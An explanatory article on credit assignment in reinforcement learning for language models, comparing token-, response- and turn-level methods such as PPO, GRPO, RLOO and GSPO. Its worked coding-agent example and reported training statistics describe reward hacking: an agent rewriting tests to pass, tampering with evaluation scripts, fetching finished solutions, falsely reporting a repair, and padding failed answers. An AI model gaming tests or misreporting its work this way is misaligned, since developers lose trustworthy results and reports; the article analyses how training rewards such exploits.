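# Token-level, response-level and tool-call-level credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models

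## How a single score becomes pressure on individual tokens

Credit assignment is the step in reinforcement learning that turns a score for a long piece of text into pressure on its individual tokens, the smallest pieces of text a language model emits, each a word or part of one. Reinforcement learning lets a system act, scores the result, and adjusts the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to imitate text, to improve them at tasks that a person or a program can score, such as answering a question helpfully or repairing software.

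The score usually arrives once, at the end, but the update has to change the probability of every token. To assign credit, developers can treat each token as a separate choice, or treat the whole response (everything the model writes between one input and its stop signal) as a single choice. When a model uses outside software over many rounds, they can also treat each round, or each command the model issues, as the choice. If the credit is unbiased, these options push the model in the same direction on average. In practice, they come with other design decisions that can change what the model learns, including which ways of cheating the score it picks up.

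### The model as a policy

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model emits a stop signal. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state $s_t$, the token drawn is the action $a_t$, and the model is the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, a function from states to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt leads to different texts on different runs, and training compares their scores.

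A model that uses software works in turns. A turn is one response from the model, followed by a reply from a user or an environment. A tool call is the part of a turn that makes outside software do something, such as run a command. An episode is the whole sequence of turns and replies up to the final score.

The score is the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training methods, describes two common sources for it: a second model that imitates human preferences, and an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses an automatic check for coding tasks that the team built from real changes to GitHub projects. When the agent has finished, a script runs a set of tests, and the reward is either pass or fail.

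Four more quantities do most of the work:

- The **return** $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode. Classical reinforcement learning often shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, but Lambert notes that language-model training usually leaves them at full size. With a single reward at the end, the return is then the same number at every step.
- The **value** $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy: the average score if the model continued from that point very many times.
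- A **baseline** is the number against which training compares a return. The value is a natural choice, and so is the average score of other attempts at the same prompt.
- The **advantage** $A_t$ is how much better an action did, or is expected to do, than the baseline at that point.

### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected return, $J(\theta)$, but a test suite is not differentiable. Changing a parameter slightly does not change whether a given piece of code passes, so no gradient can be backpropagated from the score into the model.

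The nudge does change how often the model writes that piece of code. The expected return is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its score, and the parameters affect only the probabilities. The gradient of the expected return is therefore a sum of scores times changes in probability. A change in probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so this sum is also the average, over episodes, of the score times the change in log probability. Developers can estimate that average by running the model and averaging over the episodes it produces.

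The log-probability of an episode is the sum of one term for the prompt, one for each token the model wrote, and one for each reply from the environment. Only the terms for the model's own tokens depend on $\theta$, so the others drop out of the gradient. Training therefore doesn't require knowing how the environment behaves. It also puts no direct pressure on the text a tool returns, although the model's later tokens are conditioned on that text.

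Two refinements remain. A token cannot influence rewards that came before it, so the return from that token onwards can replace the episode's total. And one can subtract a baseline. The result is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The update raises the log-probability of each token the model wrote if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The gradient term gives the direction in which the parameters move, and the advantage scales that movement and reverses it when negative.

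Williams (1992) named this rule REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and proved that, with a single constant learning rate, the average update points exactly along the gradient of expected reward. The proof holds for any baseline that does not depend on the output being evaluated.

Subtracting a baseline from the score can reduce the noise in the gradient estimate without changing its average. Suppose a model has two possible one-token answers, each with probability 0.5. The right one scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of the right answer. The true gradient of the expected score is 0.25. Without a baseline, the update is 0.5 when the model samples the right answer and 0 when it samples the wrong one, which averages 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, the right answer gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25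 and the wrong answer gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so every sample yields the true gradient. In real problems, a good baseline reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. The expected gradient stays the same because the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to one, so the effects of subtracting the same baseline for every token cancel out on average.

Tokens with the same advantage can get pushes of very different sizes, depending on how probable they were. A model computes its probabilities from logits, which are raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. When it writes a token that had probability $p$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that token's own logit is $1 - p$, and with respect to any other token's logit it is minus that other token's probability. (Williams derived the two-option version.) The logit of a token that had a 99 per cent chance is therefore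 pushed by 0.01 times the advantage, and that of a token that had a 10 per cent chance by 0.9 times the advantage. Much of a computer program is nearly determined once the first few characters of each line are written, so even a uniform advantage mostly affects the places where the model could easily have written something else.

### The credit assignment problem

Williams also treated the case that matters most for language models, an episode of many steps with one score at the end. His rule multiplies that score, minus the baseline, by the sum of the gradient terms from all the steps, so every step gets the same multiplier. The update is still correct on average, but a single episode can push individual steps in the wrong direction. When an episode fails, its sensible commands become less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure, and any mistakes in a successful episode become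 more likely. These errors average out only over many episodes.

By the early 1960s, AI researchers called this difficulty the credit assignment problem and used games such as chess to illustrate it. A game produces one result, a win or a loss, after a huge number of internal decisions, and a learning program has to divide the credit among them. Dividing it equally works when the decisions contribute more or less independently, but it works badly for a plan, in which one move makes sense only because of another. The researchers favoured breaking the task into subgoals and reinforcing success at each, which anticipates a good deal of current practice.

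Language models have made credit assignment harder because a single score can cover thousands of tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, reports that a single reasoning response runs from about 500 tokens on easy maths to more than 30,000 on competition problems. Tool-using agents take from 10 to over 100 turns. In one setup built on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. If the whole episode gets a single score, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

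*How Much, Then Where* (2026) splits the problem into deciding how much of the episode's score each action deserves and deciding how to divide that share among the action's tokens. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, avoids both decisions by giving every token in every turn the same advantage.

### Clipping, drift and reward hacking

Generating episodes takes a lot of compute, so developers prefer to take several update steps on each batch. The first step changes the model, so the batch no longer comes from the current policy. The standard correction multiplies each advantage by the importance ratio $\rho_t$, the probability of the text under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Without further limits, this correction allows updates large enough to damage the model.

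*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced PPO, which uses clipping to limit the incentive to change each token's probability. For each token, PPO maximises the smaller of two quantities, $\rho_t A_t$ and the same product with the probability ratio $\rho_t$ held between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.30 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops pushing the probability up once it passes 0.36. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops pushing the probability down once it falls below 0.24. If the probability has moved the wrong way, say down to 0.20 despite a positive advantage, the objective still pushes it back up. The probability can still pass these limits, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates meant for other tokens can change it too.

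A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts over the whole run. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the current policy's distance from it, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training code estimates this divergence from the sampled text by adding up, over the tokens written, the log-probability under the current model minus the log-probability under the reference. A token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 adds about 1.39 to the sum, which is then multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$ that the developer sets. PPO's clip compares the model with itself a few steps earlier and resets with each batch, whereas the reference model typically stays fixed throughout the run. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models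 now omit the penalty.

One reason to penalise drift from the reference model is reward hacking, which means earning a high score through behaviour the designer would not want. The policy gradient depends on the score and the probabilities of the text, not on what the designer intended. Tests are a proxy for that intention, and as *The Verification Horizon* points out, a wrong solution that passes them still earns the reward, so training reinforces it. The drift penalty is an imprecise defence because it increases with distance from the reference model, so it is very small for a short dishonest edit that the reference model would already have made occasionally.

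Such edits occur in real training. The Qwen Team ran an automated review of coding episodes by its Qwen-Turbo model, in environments the team had already hardened against leaks. The review flagged tampering with the tests in 3.69 per cent of episodes and tampering with the surrounding evaluation scripts in 8.25 per cent. Episodes with test tampering passed 47.29 per cent of the time, against 59.99 per cent for all episodes, but this doesn't show that tampering lowers the pass rate, because tasks differ in difficulty and an agent may well tamper mainly where it is already failing. The update depends on how an episode scored against the baseline for its own task, so an episode that passes through test tampering has a large positive advantage if the agent can rarely solve that task honestly. The agent retrieved the finished solution from elsewhere in 4.32 per cent of episodes, and those episodes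 passed 72.34 per cent of the time.

### A coding agent with four possible episodes

In a much smaller case with the same structure, a coding agent receives a software project with one failing test and is told to make that test pass. In each episode the agent writes 100 tokens over three turns: 20 to read the test, 60 to edit one file, and 20 to report what it did. A script then runs the test and gives the episode's only reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Under the current policy, only four episodes are possible, and they are equally likely.

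| Episode | What the agent does in the 60-token edit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Repairs the source code | 1 |
| B | Rewrites the test so that it passes | 1 |
| C | Edits the source code wrongly | 0 |
| D | Edits the source code wrongly | 0 |

The developer wanted episode A. Episode B is a reward hack, but it gets the same score as A. The value at the start, before the agent has written anything, is the expected return, (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1/2. Half of that comes from the hack.

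## Four choices hidden in the word "level"

Researchers often call a training method "token-level" or "response-level", as if the developer had made a single choice. There are really four choices, and a developer can make each one separately:

- The **decision unit** is what the formal model counts as one action: a token, a turn or a whole response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use "token-level" in this sense when they model writing as a series of choices, one per token.
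- The **reward unit** is the stretch of text or behaviour that receives its own score. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, call a reward token-level when every token has its own score.
- The **credit unit** is the stretch of text whose tokens all share one advantage. Lambert speaks of token-level advantages when a learned value function gives each token a different one.
- The **loss unit** is the stretch of text over which the training loss averages, compares old and new probabilities, and clips. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, call an objective token-level when it computes a separate importance ratio for each token.

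GRPO has been classed as both response-level and token-level. Lambert groups it with methods that treat the response as one action, because all the tokens in a response share an advantage. Zheng and colleagues call it token-level because its importance ratios are computed per token. Both descriptions are correct, since Lambert's refers to the credit unit and Zheng and colleagues' refers to the loss unit.

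### One token at a time, or one response at a time

The token-level model is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal description of a series of choices in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In Rafailov and colleagues' version for text, the state $s_t$ is again the text so far (the prompt $x$ plus the tokens already written, $y_{<t}$), and the action is the next token, $y_t$. The transition appends that token to the text, with no randomness. A reward function $r(s_t, y_t)$ gives each token a score, which can be zero. Each episode starts with a prompt drawn from a distribution and ends at the stop signal.

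The response-level model is a contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem with no next state. The context is the prompt $x$, the action is the entire response $y$, and the reward is a single value $R(x, y)$.

The bandit model treats each possible response as a separate action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. That is too many to store a probability for each, so a language model still computes the probability of a response one token at a time. This makes the bandit and token-level models equivalent in the simplest case.

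### Why the gradients are the same

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Writing $g_t$ for the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability, this gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

In the bandit model there is one action, so the update is its advantage times its gradient. With a baseline $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, that is

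$$(R - b(x)) \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

In the token-level model, each token has its own return $G_t$, and the update is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (G_t - b(x))\, g_t$$

If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, $G_t = R$ at every token, so the two updates are equal for every sampled response, not just on average.

*AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) makes this argument to correct Jang's earlier claim that treating tokens as separate actions makes the gradient noisier. He had said that the variance grows quadratically with length, but this can happen in both models. The variance of a sum of $T$ terms includes $T(T-1)/2$ pairwise covariances, or 4,950 for 100 tokens, and in the worst case they all add to the noise.

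The environment replies between the coding agent's turns, but these replies contribute nothing to the gradient, so the proof still applies. In episode B, where the agent rewrites the test, both models multiply the gradient of all 100 tokens by 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

### A baseline that follows the text

In the token-level model, each action is one token, so a baseline can depend on everything before that token. The bandit model doesn't allow this, because a baseline must not depend on the action it is evaluating, and in that model the action is the whole response.

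The expected gradient stays the same for the same reason as with a fixed baseline, that the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to one. For any given text so far,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[b(s_t)\, g_t \mid s_t\right] = b(s_t) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0$$

The average is zero for every prefix, so it is zero overall. This is true even if $b(s_t)$ comes from a badly trained value model, as long as training subtracts its prediction from the actual return.

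An accurate value does usually reduce the noise, though not at every token. By the time the coding agent writes its 20-token report, its edit has already determined the score, so an accurate value equals the score and every token in the report has an advantage of zero. With a fixed baseline of 1/2, each token would have an advantage of plus or minus 1/2, and their effects would cancel only over many episodes.

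### Better credit, same exploit

Suppose the first token of the agent's edit names the file it will change. The agent picks the test file with probability 1/4, which always leads to episode B. It picks the source code with probability 3/4, which leads to a correct repair one time in three. A single parameter sets the log-odds of picking the test file.

Training could use the raw score as the advantage of this token, or the score minus 1/2. With perfect knowledge, it could use the exact advantage of the choice, which is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for the test file and 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 for the source code. The table shows how much each episode pushes the model towards picking the test file.

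| Advantage used | A (honest repair) | B (rewrites test) | C or D (failure) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −0.250 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Score minus 1/2 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.177 |
| Exact advantage | 0.042 | 0.375 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.144 |

All three methods push the agent towards rewriting the test by the same amount on average, but the exact advantage does so more reliably. An honest repair pushes the agent away from the test file under the cruder methods, but slightly towards it under the exact advantage, because picking the source code usually fails.

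So unbiased credit at any granularity rewards the same exploits, but the granularity affects how quickly and reliably the model learns them. The equivalence holds for the average update from a given set of parameters. Two runs take different noisy steps and then sample different text, so one may find an exploit that the other never samples.

### What breaks the equivalence

The most obvious exception is adding rewards for intermediate steps, which changes what the model learns. If the developer adds 0.5 for any edit to the source code, the average push towards the test file falls from 0.125 to 0.031, and the agent is also rewarded for useless edits. If per-token rewards are already part of the task, the choice of decision unit still affects only the noise. Jang points out that the bandit model multiplies every token's gradient by the total reward, including rewards from before that token,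 which adds noise without changing the average.

Some rewards can be added to individual steps without changing how responses to the same prompt rank. Rafailov and colleagues use a 1999 result on potential-based shaping, which adds $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each step's reward, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Summed over a response, these additions cancel except for the first and last terms. If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished response, the additions shift the total reward of every response to the same prompt by the same amount. Much of the risk in process reward models, which score intermediate steps, comes from added rewards that don't have this form.

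Biased value estimates are a subtler exception. Subtracting a predicted value doesn't change the average update, but PPO usually also replaces part of the actual return with predictions to reduce noise. A parameter $\lambda$ controls how much is replaced. At $\lambda = 1$ training uses the actual return, and at $\lambda = 0$ it mostly compares the predicted values before and after a token. Suppose the value model predicts 0.2 after the agent picks the test file, when the true value is 1, and is otherwise accurate. At $\lambda = 0$, the average push towards the test file becomes −0.025 instead of +0.125. This error discourages the hack, but a different error could as easily encourage a choice that doesn't pay off. The case for estimating credit token by token therefore depends on how accurate these predictions are.

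Discounting breaks the equivalence because a single action has no later steps to discount. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a final score of 1 gives a return of 0.37 at the first of 100 tokens. Discounting also favours shortcuts, because a hack that reached the same score in 50 tokens would have a return of 0.61 at its first token. Lambert sees little reason to discount within a single response but thinks discounting may become relevant again for agents, whose tool calls are separate decisions with long-term consequences. Discounting therefore matters most when developers treat turns as actions.

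Clipping depends on the loss unit. Suppose a 100-token response has a positive advantage, and earlier updates have doubled the probability of one token and left the others unchanged. GRPO computes a ratio for each token. Zheng and colleagues set its upper limit at 1.27, so GRPO stops raising the probability of that one token but keeps raising those of the other 99. Their own method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is about 1.007 here. That exceeds GSPO's limit of 1.0004, so the entire response contributes nothing to the update.

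Averaging affects training even without clipping. Many implementations divide each response's loss by its length. In Lambert's example, this gives each token in a 4-token response 1.75 times the weight of a token in a 7-token response with the same advantage. A long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one. The debate over whether to optimise whole responses or individual tokens is largely about these effects of clipping and averaging.

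Finally, a developer can shorten the optimisation horizon, which is how many later steps' rewards influence the update to a given step. If credit stops at the end of each turn, the coding agent's first two turns get no credit for the test result, which comes after the third. The developer then has to find another source of reward for those turns, but training no longer reinforces an early step for making a later hack possible. Proposals for preventing multi-step reward hacks, which need at least two steps to work, rely on this shorter horizon.

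### Where common methods fall

The table below sorts six methods by the four units. InstructGPT is an earlier OpenAI model trained in largely the same way as ChatGPT. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), like GRPO and GSPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. ArCHer trains agents that act over many turns.

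| Method | Decision unit | Reward unit | Credit unit | Loss unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT-style PPO | Token | Response, plus a drift penalty on each token | Token | Token |
| RLOO | Response | Response | Response | Response, without ratios or clipping |
| GRPO | Response | Response | Response | Token for ratios and clipping, response for averaging |
| GSPO | Response | Response | Response | Response |
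| DPO | Response | Pair of responses | Response | Pair of responses, without clipping |
| ArCHer | Turn, with tokens as smaller actions inside it | Turn | Turn | Turn, without ratios or clipping |

In the PPO row, the reward model scores the whole response, and the software assigns that score to the last token. Each token also has its own penalty for drifting from the reference model. PPO uses a larger reward unit than decision unit. Rafailov and colleagues call it a contradiction to treat the reward as a bandit's while optimising token by token, but separating the four units removes the contradiction. RLOO subtracts the sum of the same drift penalties from the response's score, which leaves the total reward unchanged.

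DPO has no advantages in the usual sense, but its gradient gives every token of the preferred response the same positive weight and every token of the rejected response the same negative weight. DPO was first derived from the bandit model, and Rafailov and colleagues later derived the same loss from the token-level MDP, so whether its decision unit is the response or the token is a matter of interpretation.

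### The argument over which model to use

The two models can give identical updates. When researchers argue about them, they mostly disagree about the other three units.

Zhong and colleagues favour the token-level model. They note that PPO was designed for problems with many steps, yet the reward model gives it a score at only one of them. Their theoretical argument concerns how many responses a learner must try to find the best one. With $A$ possible tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner that receives only one score per response may have to try all $A^H$. If it instead receives a score for each token, equal to the log-probability that a strong expert model assigns to that token, a bad opening in one response rules out every other response that starts the same way. If the expert gives the best response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, the learner then needs at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,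 H)}$ tries. With two possible tokens, responses of three tokens and $\xi = 1$, the maximum falls from eight to four.

This saving comes from the extra information in the per-token scores. A learner that treated each token as an action but still received only one score per response would gain nothing.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained Llama-3-8B with PPO, using token-level rewards extracted from a copy of the model trained with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, the trained model had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.0 per cent, against 19.5 for ordinary PPO. It matched ordinary PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

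They then kept the total reward the same and changed only where it arrived. Rewards on every token gave 27.0 per cent, rewards at the end of each sentence 23.8, and a single reward at the end of the response 21.1. In theory, all three have the same expected policy gradient, because earlier rewards don't depend on the current token. The gap therefore points to differences in noise, value estimation or clipping rather than a different goal.

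Another variant, a form of potential-based shaping, subtracted the sum of the DPO-based rewards from the last token's reward, so that the total equalled the ordinary reward model's score. It reached 27.5 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO-based rewards helped mainly by shaping the learning process. The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled, because that baseline used a larger reward model.

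In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) favour the bandit model. They argue that appending a token is deterministic and that only finished responses have a meaningful reward, so modelling partial responses adds complexity for no benefit. A learned value function also requires keeping another model in memory. They expect the gradient noise to be manageable without one, because pretraining has already concentrated the probability on a few plausible tokens at each step.

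The experiments covered summarisation and chat, and used GPT-4 in place of human judges. One method treated the response as a single action and used a running average of past rewards as its baseline. Another treated each token as an action and used a learned baseline that depended on the prefix, but omitted PPO's clipping and its biased advantage estimates.

| Win rate (per cent) | Summarisation, Pythia-6.9B | Chat, Pythia-6.9B | Chat, Llama-7B |
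|---|---|---|---|
| Response as the action | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token as the action | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The first two rows are within about three points of each other, as expected if the choice of action affects only the noise. PPO, which also treats tokens as actions, did worse everywhere. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this mainly to bias. In their tests, PPO's reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell as they lowered $\lambda$. Clipping seems to have mattered little, since it applied less than 5 per cent of the time and removing it slightly improved performance. The Llama result probably overstates PPO's disadvantage, though. PPO's chat responses with Llama averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the other token-level method, which suggests that something went wrong in the run.

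These results come from short summaries and chat replies, so they don't show what happens in agent episodes of 100,000 tokens, where noise is a much bigger problem. They also don't contradict the results of Zhong and colleagues, who changed where the rewards arrived, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues left the reward model's score at the end of the response. Jang thinks AI labs mostly treat the response as one action because they lack good per-token rewards. Whether an answer is helpful or passes its tests is usually a property of the finished text. He thinks that if someone found reliable rewards for individual tokens, treating tokens as separate actions would greatly reduce the noise.

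## Treating the whole response as one action

Treating the whole response as one action removes the need for a model that predicts scores from partial text. The baseline only has to estimate how well the language model usually does on a given prompt, and the simplest way to do this is to sample several responses to that prompt, as RLOO and GRPO do.

### A baseline from other attempts

RLOO samples $k$ responses to one prompt and compares each score with the average of the others:

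$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

A response's own score never enters its baseline, so the baseline meets Williams's condition and the average update is correct. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses, subtracts the mean score of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

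GRPO's mean includes the response's own score, but this is harmless. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that subtracting the group mean gives the same advantages as RLOO up to a factor of $(G-1)/G$, which the learning rate can absorb.

Suppose a group for the coding agent contains each of its four possible episodes once, so that the mean score is 1/2.

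| Episode | Score | Score minus group mean | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (honest repair) | 1 | +1/2 | +2/3 | +1 |
| B (rewrites test) | 1 | +1/2 | +2/3 | +1 |
| C (failure) | 0 | −1/2 | −2/3 | −1 |
| D (failure) | 0 | −1/2 | −2/3 | −1 |

With the group mean as the baseline, all 100 tokens of A and of B get an advantage of +1/2, and all the tokens of C and D get −1/2. In B, only the 60-token edit made the test pass, but the 20 tokens for reading the test and the 20 for reporting the result get the same +1/2. If the agent falsely reports that it repaired the source code, training makes that claim more likely along with the exploit. If the agent in C read the test carefully and understood it before making a mistake in the edit, training still makes the careful reading less likely.

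Comparing several responses removes part of this error. The advantages within a group add up to zero, so if all four episodes open with the same 20 tokens, the gradient contributions from those tokens cancel exactly. After the episodes diverge, harmless text still gets credit or blame for the result of the episode it appears in, and this averages out only over many groups.

When every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. If the agent learned to rewrite the test every time, all its episodes would score 1, and training would no longer make this hack more or less likely.

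Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages most in groups where nearly all responses get the same reward. In a group of 16 with eight passes, each pass has a GRPO advantage of 1. In a group with a single pass, that pass has an advantage of 3.9. Subtracting the mean alone would give 0.5 and 0.94, so the division roughly doubles the ratio between them. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. If the model can't solve a problem honestly and only one response passes by cheating, that response gets the large advantage.

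### The evidence from preference training

In 2024, most developers who trained models on human preferences used PPO, with a value model that scored partial responses. Ahmadian and colleagues found that treating the whole response as one action worked about as well as treating each token as one. They then tested whether sampling several responses per prompt would improve results. They included RAFT in the comparison, which also samples several responses but trains the model only to imitate the best one.

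| Win rate (per cent) | Summarisation, Pythia-6.9B | Chat, Pythia-6.9B | Chat, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, four responses per prompt | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT, two responses per prompt | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

With Pythia, RLOO using four responses beat PPO by 10.3 points on summarisation and 14.5 on chat. The gap with Llama was 32 points, partly because PPO's replies were unusually short. RLOO also beat the single-response method, but it learned from more text at each step, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of its better baseline.

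The comparison with RAFT is better controlled because both methods sampled the same number of responses. RLOO did better in every setting, and it averaged 61.3 per cent with two responses, against 59.5 for RAFT with four. RLOO also learns from poor responses, by making them less likely. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward, RAFT's performance fell more than RLOO's, because RAFT trains only on the highest-ranked response and noise can change which one that is.

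"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) concludes that modelling partial responses is unnecessary for preference training. However, it doesn't test the leave-one-out baseline with tokens as actions. It also doesn't study whether the trained models learned to exploit the reward model, so a high win rate in its results doesn't show that whole-response training is safe from reward hacking.

### How length gets into the loss

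Once it has the advantages, GRPO has to combine thousands of tokens into one loss. With $|y_i|$ for the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\ell_{i,t}$ for PPO's clipped objective for its token $t$, computed with the shared advantage $\hat{A}_i$, GRPO maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{G\,|y_i|}\left(\ell_{i,1} + \dots + \ell_{i,|y_i|}\right)$$

Because of the factor $1/|y_i|$, the formula averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses. Suppose two failing responses from the same group each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Ignoring the factor $1/G$, which is the same for both, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short response and −0.001 in the long one, so the long response is penalized a tenth as much per token.

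The gradient of a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so a correct update gives each token the full advantage. Dividing each response's loss by its length instead gives every response the same total weight. If a 100-token response and a 1,000-token response both fail with an advantage of −1, the first update is the same as if their advantages were −0.01 and −0.001. Training therefore favours longer responses among failures and shorter ones among successes, where the signs are reversed.

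A model that can't solve a problem can therefore reduce its penalty by padding its answer. This incentive comes entirely from the loss, not the scoring script, so it is easy to miss when auditing an environment for exploits.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined. They suspect that developers carried it over from pretraining, where the software packs text into fixed-length blocks and dividing by that length does no harm. The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that length bias may have caused part of the growth.

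### Two corrections and their effects

Liu and colleagues' method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the divisions by response length and standard deviation. It can divide by a constant, such as the maximum response length, to keep the numbers manageable. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, still divides by the standard deviation but uses the total number of tokens in the group instead of the response length. The table applies each method to the two failing responses.

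| Method | Divides each token's loss by | Weight per token, 100-token failure | Weight per token, 1,000-token failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Length of its own response | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant, here 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| DAPO | Tokens in the group, here 5,000 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 |

The learning rate sets the overall scale, so only the comparison within each row matters. Both corrections give the two responses the same weight per token. But DAPO, unlike Dr. GRPO, gives less weight per token to prompts with long responses.

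Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition maths. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off, whereas Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter and its accuracy was about the same. This is what one would expect if GRPO's loss had encouraged padding, but Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length change.

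*DAPO* reports that in training runs with Qwen2.5-32B, very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words, which averaging within each response penalised too weakly. Response length and entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens) both rose. Switching to the token-level loss made both grow more steadily, but accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem maths exam, rose only from 41 to 42 per cent. A larger gain, from 42 to 50 per cent, came from replacing prompts on which every response got the same score, which produced no gradient.

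DAPO also discourages length through the reward. It deducts a growing amount from responses longer than 16,384 tokens, reaching a full point at 20,480. A response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point whether it is right or wrong. Unlike correcting the loss, which restores the original goal, this deduction adds a new one, so a correct long solution now scores less than a correct short one.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses DAPO as its default method, with a reward that depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer.

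### One ratio for the whole response

The importance ratio raises its own problem with length. Suppose several updates have made every token of a 1,000-token response 1 per cent more likely. The response as a whole has become $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as likely. If training used that number as a weight, one response would drown out the rest of the batch. GSPO takes the geometric mean over the tokens instead:

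$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

In this example, the normalised value is 1.01. Zheng and colleagues normalise this way so that a few tokens can't cause wild swings and the same clipping limits work for responses of any length.

GSPO's clipping limits are looser for longer responses. Its upper limit of 1.0004 allows a 1,000-token response to become about 1.5 times as likely, and a 10,000-token response about 55 times as likely.

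Zheng and colleagues justify GSPO by arguing that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. They say GRPO misuses importance sampling, because a ratio corrects for a changed policy only on average over many samples, and GRPO has just one sample from each next-token distribution. The resulting noise builds up over long responses and can make training collapse. But GSPO's ratio isn't the correct weight for the response either. The correct weight would be 21,000, which GSPO replaces with the geometric mean to keep training stable.

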